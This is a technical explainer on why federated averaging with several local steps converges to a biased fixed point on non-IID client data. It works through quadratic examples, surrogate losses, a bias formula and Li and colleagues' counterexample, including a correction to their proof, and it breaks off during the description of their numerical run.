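# Why federated averaging can converge to the wrong point on non-IID data, and what a decaying learning rate fixes

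## Federated averaging and the problem it is meant to solve

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data held by many parties while the raw data stay with each party. The parties, known as clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends every client a copy of the current model, the clients train their copies on their own data, and the server combines the results into a new model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term along with federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm from which most later work starts.

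They had phones in mind, where the text that people type is excellent training data for a keyboard that predicts the next word, but includes passwords and private messages. By 2021 Google was using federated learning for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for its QuickType keyboard, according to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021). Medicine has a similar difficulty. Patient records are plentiful in total but sit in many health systems that cannot easily pool them, as Boutros (2026) notes in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*. Ten years on, *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* (Wang and Pu, 2026) still treats federated averaging as a classical algorithm of the field, and differences between clients' data as a central concern.

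### The objective and its solution

A model is a list of numbers w, its parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the model does on an example. Suppose client k holds n_k examples, and let F_k(w) be the average loss of model w on them. Federated averaging is meant to minimise the weighted average of these local losses,

F(w) = Σ p_k F_k(w),

where the weights p_k are not negative and add up to one. The usual choice is p_k = n_k/n, with n the total number of examples. F is then exactly the average loss over all the clients' data taken together, so its minimiser is the model that one would want from training on the pooled data.

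The gradient ∇F(w) is the vector of slopes of F at w, and it is zero at a minimum. Since the gradient of a weighted average is the weighted average of the gradients, a solution w* satisfies

Σ p_k ∇F_k(w*) = 0.

The weighted sum of the client gradients must be zero at w*, but the individual gradients ∇F_k(w*) usually are not. Suppose two clients, A and B, have equal weights and the model has a single parameter. Let F_A(w) = ½w², which is smallest at 0, and F_B(w) = (3/2)(w − 4)², which is smallest at 4. Their gradients are w and 3(w − 4), which cancel at w* = 3. At that point A's gradient is 3 and B's is −3, so either client training alone would move away from w* toward its own minimum.

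The joint minimiser also differs from the average of the clients' own minimisers, which is 2, because B's loss is steeper than A's and so counts for more. *Federated Optimization* (2016) uses this point to dismiss the simplest method, in which every client trains to its own optimum and the server averages the results once. That average need not solve the joint problem, and repeating the procedure gives the same answer.

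A convex loss has the shape of a single bowl or trough, so any point with zero gradient is a minimum. Neural network losses are not convex, and their gradients can be zero at many points. For these losses, a "solution" means any point where the gradient of F is zero.

### One round of the algorithm

Training proceeds in rounds. When every client takes part, a round goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current model w to all clients.
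2. Each client k starts a local model w_k at w and takes E gradient steps on its own loss, each of the form w_k ← w_k − η∇F_k(w_k). The number η is the client learning rate, which sets the size of the steps.
3. The clients send back their local models, and the server replaces w with the weighted average Σ p_k w_k.

Equivalently, each client returns the change w_k − w, and the server averages the changes and adds the result to w. Wang and colleagues prefer this form because it allows a server learning rate, a factor by which the server scales the averaged change before adding it. Plain federated averaging sets this factor to 1. McMahan and colleagues use E for the number of full passes over a client's data, but here E is the number of single gradient steps.

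Full participation is realistic for a dozen hospitals but not for millions of phones, of which typically fewer than 1% are available at any moment. The server then works with a subset of m out of the N clients, whose weights no longer add up to one and must be adjusted. It can divide each weight by their sum, or multiply each by N/m. *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) analyses the second method for uniformly drawn subsets, where the total equals one on average over the draws. Partial participation also adds randomness, since different subsets pull the model in different directions, so the effect of the local steps alone is easiest to see when all clients take part.

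### Why clients take several steps

Federated averaging has phones do extra local work because communication is slow. McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, and expected phones to participate only while charging on an unmetered connection, for a few rounds a day. Computation takes very little time because each phone has little data and a fairly fast processor. *Federated Optimization* models total time as the number of rounds multiplied by (c + T), where c is the communication time per round and T is the computation time. If c is much larger than T, extra local work hardly lengthens a round, so it saves time overall if it reduces the number of rounds.

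Federated averaging can greatly reduce the number of rounds needed to train a model. In one experiment, McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on 10 million social-media posts, treating each of the more than 500,000 authors as a client. Reaching 10.5% accuracy took 820 rounds with one gradient step per round and 35 with federated averaging.

### One local step is gradient descent

Set E = 1 and let every client compute its exact gradient on all of its data. The server's average is then

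Σ p_k (w − η∇F_k(w)) = w − η∇F(w),

which is one step of ordinary gradient descent on F. In the example above, a round that starts at the solution w = 3 moves A to 3 − 3η and B to 3 + 3η, and the average is 3 again. The converse holds too. If a round with E = 1 leaves w unchanged, then η∇F(w) must be zero, so w is a solution.

Whether gradient descent gets to the solution, and how fast, depends on the curvature of the loss, that is, on how quickly its gradient changes from place to place. In one dimension the curvature is the second derivative (1 for F_A and 3 for F_B). In more dimensions it is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, and it can differ by direction. Two standard assumptions keep it within limits:

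- A loss is *smooth* with constant L if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. For a convex loss with second derivatives, this means that the curvature is nowhere greater than L.
- A loss is *strongly convex* with constant μ > 0 if its curvature is at least μ everywhere and in every direction. Such a loss is a bowl without flat stretches, and it has exactly one minimiser.

The ratio L/μ is the condition number, written κ. Linear and logistic regression meet both assumptions if the loss includes a penalty on large parameters, but neural networks generally do not.

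For losses that do, Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, give short proofs of the classical result. With any constant learning rate η of at most 1/L, the model w_t after t steps of gradient descent satisfies

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ ‖w_0 − w*‖².

The right-hand side shrinks to zero even though η is constant. With η = 1/L, each step multiplies the bound by 1 − 1/κ, so cutting the squared distance by a factor of a million takes at most about 14κ steps, or 140 steps for a condition number of 10 and 14,000 for a condition number of 1,000. A large κ corresponds to a long, narrow valley. The steep walls limit the size of a safe step, so progress along the shallow floor is slow.

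All of this assumes exact gradients. In practice, a client often estimates its gradient from a small random batch of its data, which introduces random error called gradient noise. At w* the exact gradient of F is zero but a noisy estimate usually is not, so steps of constant size keep moving the model around the solution. *Fast Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent under a Strong Growth Condition* (2013) states the usual contrast, that noisy gradient methods need shrinking steps to guarantee convergence and exact ones do not. This reason to decay the learning rate has nothing to do with differences between clients, so finding out whether those differences do harm on their own requires studying federated averaging with exact gradients.

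### IID and non-IID data

Client data is IID ("independent and identically distributed") when all clients draw their data from the same distribution. Each local loss F_k then approximates F, and does so well if the client has plenty of data. A step that helps one client tends to help them all. With non-IID data, the distributions differ from client to client, and F_k can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of F.

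The standard illustration uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. For the IID version, McMahan and colleagues shuffled the 60,000 training images and gave 600 to each of 100 clients. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit, cut the sorted list into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each client two blocks, so most clients had examples of only two digits. A client that has only threes and sevens can lower its loss by never predicting any other digit, which makes its model a very poor classifier of all ten.

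They then counted the rounds that a small convolutional network needed to reach 99% test accuracy, with a tenth of the clients taking part in each round and the learning rate tuned for each setting. With one full-gradient step per round, the network took 626 rounds on the shuffled data and 483 on the two-digit data. With five such steps, the shuffled count fell to 179 but the two-digit count rose to 1,000. With about 1,200 small-batch steps, the counts were 18 on the shuffled data and 173 on the two-digit data. More local work eventually saved rounds in both cases, but it saved much less when the clients' data differed, and a moderate amount increased the number of rounds in that case.

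Non-IID data are not always harder, however. When the same team trained a character-level language model on Shakespeare, with each speaking role as a client, local steps produced a 95-fold reduction in the number of rounds needed to reach a target accuracy, against 13-fold on an IID version of the same text. They suspected that a few roles with many lines explained the larger reduction. These round counts measure speed, but they don't show where the model would end up if training continued indefinitely.

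### The state of the theory before 2019

The 2016 paper tested the method by training more than 2,000 models but did not prove that it converges. It acknowledged that for non-convex losses, averaging the parameters of separately trained models can produce an arbitrarily bad model, though averaging worked well in its experiments when the models had started from the same parameters. Li and colleagues later described the method as an "effective heuristic", which seems fair.

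The first convergence proofs covered the IID case. When the data are IID and every client participates, researchers usually call the procedure local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the noisy form of gradient descent. In *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, Stich (2018) proved that on convex problems it matches the convergence rate of a method that communicates after every step, while reducing the number of communication rounds by a factor of up to √T, where T is the total number of steps. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) acknowledges that the IID assumption almost never holds in practice, but justifies it as a simplification that provides a baseline. The assumption also hides the difficulty, because if all the local losses were identical, every client's gradient would be zero at w*, and exact local steps would leave the model there.

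Few analyses avoided the IID assumption. According to Li and colleagues, those that appeared in 2019 still required every client to participate in every round, and an earlier proof for a related algorithm, FedProx, did not apply to plain federated averaging because it relied on an extra term in each client's loss. Li and colleagues proved convergence without assuming IID data or full participation, for smooth, strongly convex losses. Their guarantee holds only for a decaying learning rate, however, and they gave an example in which a constant learning rate leads to the wrong point.

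*Federated Optimization* lists as its first desirable property that an algorithm that starts at the optimal solution, w*, should stay there. Federated averaging with E = 1 and exact gradients has this property, and, as shown above, w* is the only model that a round leaves unchanged. With E = 2, each client computes its first gradient at the shared model but its second at the point it reached after its own first step, and the definition of w* does not guarantee that these second gradients cancel. This raises the question of whether a model that is not a solution can stay unchanged after a full round.

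## The point where federated averaging settles

A full round of federated averaging can leave a model unchanged even if the model is not a solution. A model that a round leaves unchanged is a *fixed point* of the algorithm, written w̃. If the server sends out w̃ and averages the clients' models after their E steps, it gets w̃ back. The clients move away from w̃ during the round, but their movements cancel in the average.

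The condition for this follows from adding up one round. Let w_k⁽ʲ⁾ be client k's model after j local steps, so that w_k⁽⁰⁾ is the shared model w. Each step subtracts η times the client's gradient at its current model. Over the round, client k therefore moves by −η times the sum of the E gradients it computed on the way, and the server's model stays put exactly when these movements average to zero:

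Σ_k p_k [∇F_k(w_k⁽⁰⁾) + ∇F_k(w_k⁽¹⁾) + … + ∇F_k(w_k⁽ᴱ⁻¹⁾)] = 0.

Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, proved that if federated averaging with exact gradients converges at all, its limit satisfies this equation. For E = 1 the equation reduces to the definition of w*. For E = 2 it becomes

Σ p_k [∇F_k(w) + ∇F_k(w − η∇F_k(w))] = 0.

Since the second gradients need not cancel at w*, Pathak and Wainwright concluded that the limit need not be a solution, even with convex losses and exact gradients. Malinovsky and colleagues reached the same conclusion separately in 2020. Charles and Konečný credit both groups in *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods* (2020) and identify the loss the algorithm minimises instead.

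### The fixed point for quadratic losses

For quadratic losses one can solve the equation exactly, which is why much of the theory starts there. *Faster to the Wrong Answer* (2026), a recent analysis of the fixed point, still uses this class of losses. Suppose that

F_k(w) = ½ (w − w_k*)ᵀ A_k (w − w_k*),

where w_k* is client k's own minimiser and the matrix A_k is its curvature, which is the same everywhere. Linear regression with squared error has this form. The gradient is A_k(w − w_k*), so one local step multiplies the client's displacement from its minimiser by I − ηA_k, where I is the identity matrix. After E steps the displacement is (I − ηA_k)ᴱ(w − w_k*), and the client has moved by −C_k(w − w_k*), with

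C_k = I − (I − ηA_k)ᴱ.

Setting the weighted average of the movements to zero gives the fixed-point equation

Σ p_k [I − (I − ηA_k)ᴱ] (w̃ − w_k*) = 0,

and solving it for w̃ gives

w̃ = (Σ p_k C_k)⁻¹ Σ p_k C_k w_k*.

The inverse exists if η is below 1/L, where L is the largest curvature of any client. The true solution has the same form with A_k in place of C_k:

w* = (Σ p_k A_k)⁻¹ Σ p_k A_k w_k*.

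Both w* and w̃ are weighted averages of the clients' minimisers, but their weights differ. In w*, a client's weight is proportional to its curvature. In w̃, it is proportional to C_k, which in one dimension is the fraction of the distance to its own minimiser that the client covers in a round. When η and E are small, this fraction is close to ηE times the curvature, so the two sets of weights nearly match. But a client taking steps of safe size can't cover more than the whole distance. A high-curvature client gets close to that limit early in the round, while a low-curvature client keeps moving. Further local steps therefore shift weight from high-curvature clients to low-curvature ones.

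### An example with two clients

Take two equally weighted clients and a model with a single parameter. Let F₁(w) = w²/2, with curvature 1 and its minimum at 0, and F₂(w) = 2(w − 1)², with curvature 4 and its minimum at 1. The gradients are w and 4(w − 1), which cancel at w* = 0.8. Because the clients' minimisers are 0 and 1, the fixed point is just client 2's share of the total:

w̃ = C₂/(C₁ + C₂), with C₁ = 1 − (1 − η)ᴱ and C₂ = 1 − (1 − 4η)ᴱ.

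The table below gives the values for a learning rate of η = 0.1. The last column is the overall loss F, whose minimum is 0.200.

| Local steps E | C₁ | C₂ | Fixed point w̃ | F(w̃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.640 | 0.771 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.922 | 0.693 | 0.214 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.994 | 0.604 | 0.248 |
| 20 | 0.878 | 1.000 | 0.532 | 0.290 |
| no limit | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.313 |

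With two local steps the loss is barely higher than the minimum, but with ten it is 24% higher.

When a round with E = 10 starts at the solution, w = 0.8, client 1's first gradient is 0.8 and client 2's is −0.8, so the first steps cancel. After that, each step multiplies client 1's gradient by 0.9 and client 2's by 0.6. Client 1's gradients run 0.8, 0.72, 0.648 and so on, and client 2's run −0.8, −0.48, −0.288 and so on. Over the round, client 1's gradients add up to 6.51 times its first one, and client 2's to only 2.48 times. Most of client 2's gradient disappears in the first few steps, so its total movement understates how strongly its loss opposes a move away from 1. Client 1 ends at 0.279 and client 2 at 0.999, so the average moves from 0.8 to 0.639.

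The next round starts from 0.639, where client 1's gradient is smaller and client 2's is larger. The shared model keeps falling until the two clients' total movements match. At w̃ = 0.604, client 1 moves 0.393 to the left and client 2 moves 0.393 to the right, so averaging leaves the model unchanged. The gradient of F there is −0.49, so an ordinary gradient step would still improve the model.

The bottom row of the table shows the limit in which every client trains to its own minimum in each round. The fixed point is then the plain average of the clients' minimisers, regardless of their curvatures. Malekmohammadi, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2021), in *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning*, describe this limit for clients in general, and Charles and Konečný prove the result for all strongly convex quadratic losses. One-shot averaging produces the same point, which *Federated Optimization*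 used in 2016 to dismiss that method. As E grows, federated averaging therefore moves from gradient descent on the pooled loss towards one-shot averaging, which it was supposed to improve on.

In the table, the fixed point always lies between the solution and the average of the minimisers, but this can fail if η is too large. Charles and Konečný give an example with two equally weighted clients, one with curvature 1 and its minimum at 1, the other with curvature 2 and its minimum at ½. The solution is 2/3, and with E = 2 the fixed point is (4 − 3η)/(6 − 5η). As η rises toward 6/5, the fixed point grows without bound, even though the server's models still converge to it. At η = 1.1 it is 1.4, which lies outside the range spanned by the two minimisers. The second client's steps at this learning rate overshoot its minimum by more each time, but averaging with the first client's stable steps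 keeps the server's models converging. Charles and Konečný therefore advise choosing a client learning rate that suits every client's loss, not just the average. Any η below 1/L meets this condition.

### The loss that federated averaging minimises

For quadratic losses, the clients' local steps amount to a single step of gradient descent on a different loss. Each gradient that a client computes is its previous one multiplied by I − ηA_k, so the E gradients of a round add up to Q_k∇F_k(w), where

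Q_k = I + (I − ηA_k) + … + (I − ηA_k)ᴱ⁻¹.

Charles and Konečný call Q_k the distortion matrix. The product Q_k∇F_k(w) equals Q_kA_k(w − w_k*), and this is the gradient of another quadratic loss,

F̃_k(w) = ½ (w − w_k*)ᵀ Q_kA_k (w − w_k*).

The weighted average F̃ = Σ p_k F̃_k is the *surrogate loss*. A round of federated averaging with exact gradients is the step w ← w − η∇F̃(w), and the fixed point w̃ is the minimiser of F̃.

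If η is below 1/L, each client's surrogate loss has the same minimiser as its true loss but a different curvature. A client training alone would therefore converge to its true minimiser. The error arises when the server combines clients whose curvatures have been distorted to different degrees. In the example with η = 0.1 and E = 10, the surrogate curvatures are 6.51 for client 1 and 9.94 for client 2, a ratio of about 1.5 between client 2 and client 1, whereas the true ratio is 4. With a single local step, Q_k is the identity matrix, so the surrogate loss is the true loss.

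In several variants of federated averaging, the server treats the averaged change as a gradient and feeds it into a more elaborate optimiser, such as momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, or Adam, which scales the step separately for each parameter. The averaged change is a gradient of F̃, so, as Charles and Konečný point out, a different server optimiser can change how fast the model gets to the minimiser of F̃ but not the point it converges to.

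The server learning rate does not affect the fixed point, because it only multiplies the averaged change, which is zero there. Patel (2025) shows this when deriving the fixed point in *What Makes Local Updates Effective*. In the example with ten local steps, each round of plain federated averaging removes 82% of the remaining distance to 0.604. Halving the server learning rate reduces this to 41% per round, but the model still ends at 0.604. Halving the client learning rate changes the surrogate loss and moves the fixed point to about 0.690.

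Whether the fixed point is a failure depends partly on the user's goals. In *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* (2021), Charles and Konečný argue that local steps speed up convergence but lead to a less accurate point, and that a user with few rounds may reasonably accept this trade-off. Convergence is faster because the surrogate loss has a smaller condition number, which also affects how much decaying the learning rate slows training.

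Patel makes the stronger claim that w̃ may sometimes be the better model. Local steps reduce a client's influence in the directions where its loss is most sharply curved. If the sharp curvature comes from overfitting or malicious data, this could protect the shared model from a single bad client. Patel supports this with a simulation of how one sharply curved outlier affects the fixed point, but doesn't test whether the resulting model predicts better on new data. In linear regression, however, a client's curvature measures how precisely its data determine the parameters, so reducing the influence of high-curvature clients often discounts the most informative ones. The size of the discount also depends on η and E, which people usually choose for speed.

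### A formula for other losses

When the losses are not quadratic, the curvature changes along each client's path, and w̃ generally has no closed form. The surrogate loss is no longer exact either. With more than one parameter, the averaged change need not be the gradient of any function. We can still approximate the bias when the clients do not move far in a round.

Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, did this for smooth, strongly convex losses with three derivatives. Let H_k be the Hessian of F_k at the solution w*, and let H = Σ p_k H_k be the Hessian of F there. Then

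w̃ − w* ≈ (η(E − 1)/2) · H⁻¹ Σ p_k (H_k − H) ∇F_k(w*),

with an error of order η²E². Mangold and colleagues state the result for equal weights, but the reasoning is the same for any p_k.

The formula comes from a short calculation. Start a round at w* and write g_k for ∇F_k(w*). After j local steps, client k has moved by about −jηg_k, so its gradient has changed from g_k to about g_k − jηH_kg_k. Adding up the gradients for j = 0 to E − 1 gives

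E g_k − (ηE(E − 1)/2) H_k g_k.

The weighted average of the g_k is zero, so the averaged sum reduces to −(ηE(E − 1)/2) Σ p_k H_k g_k. For the round to leave the model unchanged, the starting point must shift by some δ that cancels this term. The shift adds about EHδ to the averaged sum, so δ is about (η(E − 1)/2) H⁻¹ Σ p_k H_k g_k. Because the g_k average to zero, we can replace H_k with H_k − H in the sum, which shows that the bias depends on how the clients' curvatures differ from the average and how those differences line up with the clients' gradients.

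In the two-client example, H₁ = 1, H₂ = 4 and H = 2.5, and the gradients at the solution are 0.8 and −0.8. The average of (H_k − H)g_k is

½ [(−1.5)(0.8) + (1.5)(−0.8)] = −1.2,

and dividing by 2.5 gives −0.48. With η = 0.001 and E = 10, the factor η(E − 1)/2 is 0.0045, so the predicted bias is −0.00216. The exact fixed-point equation gives −0.00216 as well. The minus sign means that the model settles to the left of the solution, toward the client with the lower curvature.

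The approximation gets worse as ηE grows:

| η | E | Predicted bias | Exact bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | −0.00216 | −0.00216 |
| 0.01 | 10 | −0.0216 | −0.0220 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −0.216 | −0.196 |
| 0.1 | 50 | −1.176 | −0.299 |

The last row is far outside the range of the theorem, which requires η to be at most 1/E and at most 1/(2L). The predicted bias keeps growing with E, but the true bias levels off at −0.3, where each client reaches its own minimum.

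For small steps, the bias is proportional to η(E − 1), so taking ten times as many steps of a tenth of the size leaves it almost unchanged. In the example, η = 0.1 with 10 local steps gives a fixed point of 0.604, and η = 0.01 with 100 local steps gives 0.608. As η shrinks further with ηE held at 1, the fixed point stays at 0.608. The error therefore depends on how far clients travel between averages, and it would occur even if their steps were small enough to follow each client's slope exactly.

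Malekmohammadi and colleagues derived the same dependence on η(E − 1) for least squares, then tested it by varying η and E on three problems. For least squares and logistic regression, the product almost completely determined the final loss when η and E were moderate. The logistic regression result is more informative than the least squares one because the curvature of the logistic loss varies, so the exact formula for quadratics does not apply. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST for 200 rounds, the product predicted the final loss poorly. This is not surprising, since the network's loss is not convex and 200 rounds may have been too few to reach any fixed point.

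### How quickly the model gets there

A fixed point would matter less if the algorithm rarely reached it. For smooth, strongly convex losses, however, Mangold and colleagues proved that federated averaging with exact gradients has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from any start. If η is at most 1/(2L), the server's model w_t after t rounds satisfies

‖w_t − w̃‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)ᴱᵗ ‖w_0 − w̃‖²,

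where μ is the smallest curvature of any client. This is a linear rate, meaning that each round cuts the remaining distance by at least a fixed percentage. It has the same form as the classical bound for gradient descent, with the total number of local steps, Et, in the exponent and w̃ in place of w*.

The proof compares two copies of the algorithm that start a round from different models. When a client takes one gradient step from each model, the squared distance between them is multiplied by at most 1 − ημ. After E steps it has been multiplied by at most (1 − ημ)ᴱ, and averaging over clients preserves this bound. A round therefore always brings two different models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is exactly one model that a round leaves unchanged, and repeated rounds converge to it. The argument does not use the definition of w*, so it does not show that this model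 is the solution.

Here is the two-client example again with η = 0.1, started at w = 0. The solution is 0.8.

| Round | Model with E = 1 | Model with E = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.497 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 0.585 |
| 5 | 0.610 | 0.604 |
| 10 | 0.755 | 0.604 |
| 20 | 0.797 | 0.604 |

With ten local steps (E = 10), the model is far ahead of the one-step version after two rounds but has stopped improving by the fifth. By then the one-step version has just overtaken it and continues to the solution. Even when a run with E = 10 starts exactly at the solution, 0.8, it moves away to 0.639, 0.610 and then 0.605. From either starting point, the server's model settles quickly, and watching it alone would not reveal that a better model was available.

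With noisy gradients, the server's model keeps fluctuating, but its long-run distribution settles. Mangold and colleagues calculated the mean of that distribution. For quadratic losses, the mean is w̃, so averaging the server's models over many rounds would remove the fluctuations but not the heterogeneity bias. For other losses, the noise adds a second shift that depends on the third derivatives of the loss. This shift appears even when all clients have the same data, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of clients N grows. The heterogeneity bias does not shrink in this way, so adding a thousand copies of each client to the example would leave its fixed point at 0.604.

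## The counterexample of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues posted their example of this failure in 2019, before the papers that derived the fixed point in general, and published it at ICLR in 2020. They meant it to show that the decaying learning rate in their convergence proof is necessary, not a weakness of the proof.

Their Theorem 4 asserts that there is a smooth, strongly convex problem on which federated averaging goes wrong for any fixed learning rate and any E above 1, even with exact gradients and every client taking part. For small η, the distance between the fixed point and the solution satisfies

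‖w̃ − w*‖ ≥ c (E − 1) η ‖w*‖,

where c > 0 depends on the problem. Theorem 5, in the appendix, names the problem and replaces the hidden constant with an explicit one.

### The construction

The problem is a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² on large parameters. There are N clients with equal weights and a model with Np + 1 parameters, where p is at least 2. Write w_i for the i-th parameter. Leaving out the penalty and a constant, the clients' losses add up to

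½ [(1 − w_1)² + (w_1 − w_2)² + … + (w_{Np} − w_{Np+1})² + w_{Np+1}²].

Each square is one data point of the regression. The first pulls w_1 toward 1, the last pulls w_{Np+1} toward 0, and the others pull neighbouring parameters together. Expanding the squares gives ½wᵀAw − bᵀw plus a constant, where b = (1, 0, …, 0) and A is tridiagonal, with 2 on the diagonal and −1 directly above and below it.

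Li and colleagues split this chain into N overlapping pieces. Client k gets the squares that link parameters (k − 1)p + 1 through kp + 1, so neighbouring clients share exactly one parameter. Client 1 also gets (1 − w_1)², the only source of the linear term b, and client N also gets the last square. Thus A = A_1 + … + A_N, where each A_k is zero outside its own block of p + 1 rows and columns. Each client holds p or p + 1 data points, and adding blank points makes the counts equal, so the error cannot come from unequal amounts of data.

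With μ = 0, the chain has to drop from 1 to 0 in Np + 2 steps, and the sum of the squared drops is smallest when they are all equal. The solution is therefore a straight line, w*_i = 1 − i/(Np + 2). Client 1's own loss is smallest when all its parameters are 1, client N's when all of its are 0, and any other client's when its parameters are equal to each other.

### Two clients, worked by hand

The smallest case has N = 2, p = 2 and μ = 0, which gives five parameters. The two losses are

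F_1(w) = ½ [(1 − w_1)² + (w_1 − w_2)² + (w_2 − w_3)²],

F_2(w) = ½ [(w_3 − w_4)² + (w_4 − w_5)² + w_5²],

and their curvature matrices are

```
      |  2 -1  0  0  0 |          | 0  0  0  0  0 |
      | -1  2 -1  0  0 |          | 0  0  0  0  0 |
A_1 = |  0 -1  1  0  0 |    A_2 = | 0  0  1 -1  0 |
      |  0  0  0  0  0 |          | 0  0 -1  2 -1 |
      |  0  0  0  0  0 |          | 0  0  0 -1  2 |
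```

The solution is w* = (5, 4, 3, 2, 1)/6. Client 1's gradient at w* is A_1w* − b = (0, 0, −1/6, 0, 0), and client 2's is A_2w* = (0, 0, 1/6, 0, 0). The gradients differ only in the component for w_3, the parameter the clients share, and they sum to zero.

Now start a round with E = 2 at the solution. In the first step, client 1 raises its copy of w_3 by η/6 and client 2 lowers its copy by the same amount. In the second step, client 1's data pull w_2 toward the raised w_3, so w_2 goes up by η²/6. Client 2's data likewise pull w_4 down by η²/6. The changes to w_3 cancel in the average, but client 2 has no data about w_2 and client 1 has none about w_4. The server therefore only halves those two changes, and the model leaves the solution by

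(η²/12) · (0, 1, 0, −1, 0).

Over many rounds these shifts build up until the rest of the chain pulls back equally hard. The bias formula of Mangold and colleagues gives the resting place for small η. Multiplying each client's gradient by its curvature matrix and adding the results gives (0, 1/6, 0, −1/6, 0). Solving Ax = (0, 1/6, 0, −1/6, 0) gives x = (1/18, 1/9, 0, −1/9, −1/18), and multiplying by (E − 1)η/2 gives

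w̃ − w* ≈ (E − 1)η · (1/36, 1/18, 0, −1/18, −1/36).

The first two parameters end up too high and the last two too low. Client 1's parameters have moved toward 1 and client 2's toward 0, and the drop between them has become steeper around the parameter they share.

### The proof

Li and colleagues prove the general case with μ = 0 first. Each local step is a linear operation, so a whole round is one too. It takes the server's model from w to Mw + c, where

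M = (1/N) Σ (I − ηA_k)ᴱ

and

c = (η/N) [I + (I − ηA_1) + … + (I − ηA_1)ᴱ⁻¹] b.

Only client 1 contributes to c because only client 1 holds the linear term.

The next step is to show that repeated rounds converge. With μ = 0 no client's loss is strongly convex, since a client's data do not constrain the parameters outside its block at all. A single client therefore does not bring two different models closer together in every direction, but the average over clients does. All eigenvalues of A_k lie between 0 and 4, so for η below 1/4 those of I − ηA_k lie between 0 and 1, and raising such a matrix to a higher power can only shrink the quantity xᵀ(I − ηA_k)ᴱx. For any vector x of length one, this gives

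xᵀMx ≤ xᵀ(I − (η/N)A)x < 1.

The last inequality is strict because A is positive definite: between them, the clients' data constrain every direction. M is thus a contraction, and the server's models converge from any start to

w̃ = (I − M)⁻¹c.

For E = 1 this formula reduces to A⁻¹b, which is w*.

At the other extreme, every client trains to convergence in each round. Li and colleagues show that the first p parameters of the fixed point are then exactly 1 and the last p are exactly 0, which rules out the straight line. In between, each middle client makes all its parameters equal to their average, so those it shares with no other client settle at a common level. A shared parameter settles halfway between the levels of its two clients. It follows that each middle client's level is the mean of its neighbours' levels, so the levels go down in equal steps from 1 to 0. The result is a staircase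 with one flat stretch per client instead of a straight line. With five clients, the levels are 1, 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 0.

For finite E above 1, the proof expands M and c in powers of η. Let V = Σ A_k². Then

I − M = (Eη/N) A − (E(E − 1)η²/2N) V + terms of order η³,

c = (Eη/N) b − (E(E − 1)η²/2N) A_1b + terms of order η³.

The difference w̃ − w* solves (I − M)(w̃ − w*) = c − (I − M)w*. Since b = Aw*, the terms of order η on the right cancel, leaving (E(E − 1)η²/2N)(V − A_1A)w*. Dividing out the leading part of I − M gives

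w̃ − w* = ((E − 1)η/2) A⁻¹(V − A_1A)w* + terms of order η².

The eigenvalues of A are at most 4, so multiplying a vector by A⁻¹ shrinks it by a factor of at most 4. From here Li and colleagues arrive at the inequality of Theorem 5, for η small enough:

‖w̃ − w*‖ ≥ ((E − 1)η/16) ‖A_1A_2w*‖.

### An error in the last step

The printed proof (Lemma 6 of the paper) gets from V − A_1A to A_1A_2 by means of an identity that is false. It replaces V − A_1A with A_1(A_2 + … + A_N), then drops every product except A_1A_2 because the other blocks do not overlap with client 1's. But A_1A contains A_1², which cancels only the first term of V. The correct identity is

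V − A_1A = Σ_{k≥2} A_k² − A_1 Σ_{k≥2} A_k.

In the two-client case, the printed version gives (V − A_1A)w* = (0, −1/6, 1/6, 0, 0), but the correct vector is (0, 1/6, 0, −1/6, 0). With the printed vector, the first two parameters would settle too low instead of too high. The theorem uses only the vector's length, which is the same for both.

The inequality survives for any number of clients when μ = 0. The following check is not in the paper; it uses the client gradients at the solution. Let s = 1/(Np + 2) be the size of each drop along the straight line. Where clients k and k + 1 share parameter j, client k's gradient is −s in that coordinate and client k + 1's is +s. All other entries are zero. Now (V − A_1A)w* is the same vector as Σ A_k∇F_k(w*), because A_1b = A_1Aw*. Each shared parameter j contributes

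s · (A_{k+1} − A_k)e_j = s · (e_{j−1} − e_{j+1}),

where e_j is the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. If p is 3 or more, these contributions occupy different coordinates, and the total has 2(N − 1) entries of size s. If p = 2, neighbouring contributions partly cancel and two entries of size s remain. Either way, the length is at least √2·s.

The vector in the theorem, A_1A_2w*, equals s · (e_{p+1} − e_p) and has length √2·s, so replacing the true vector with it never overstates the displacement. The leading part of the displacement is at least ((E − 1)η/8)‖A_1A_2w*‖. This is twice what the theorem requires, and the extra factor of 2 covers the terms of order η² once η is small enough.

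The problem in Theorem 4 must be strongly convex, so the clients need a positive μ. Li and colleagues therefore replace each A_k with A_k + μI and repeat the argument. The last step does not carry over exactly, because the products that vanished before no longer vanish. But the solution and the leading displacement both change continuously with μ, and the inequality holds with a positive margin at μ = 0, so it also holds for sufficiently small positive μ. This is enough to prove Theorem 4.

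### The numerical run

Li and colleagues also ran the example with N = 5, p = 4 and μ = 0.0002, which gives 21 parameters. At a constant learning rate, the overall loss reached its minimum only for E = 1. For the decaying runs they used

η_t = (1/5)/(5 + a·t),

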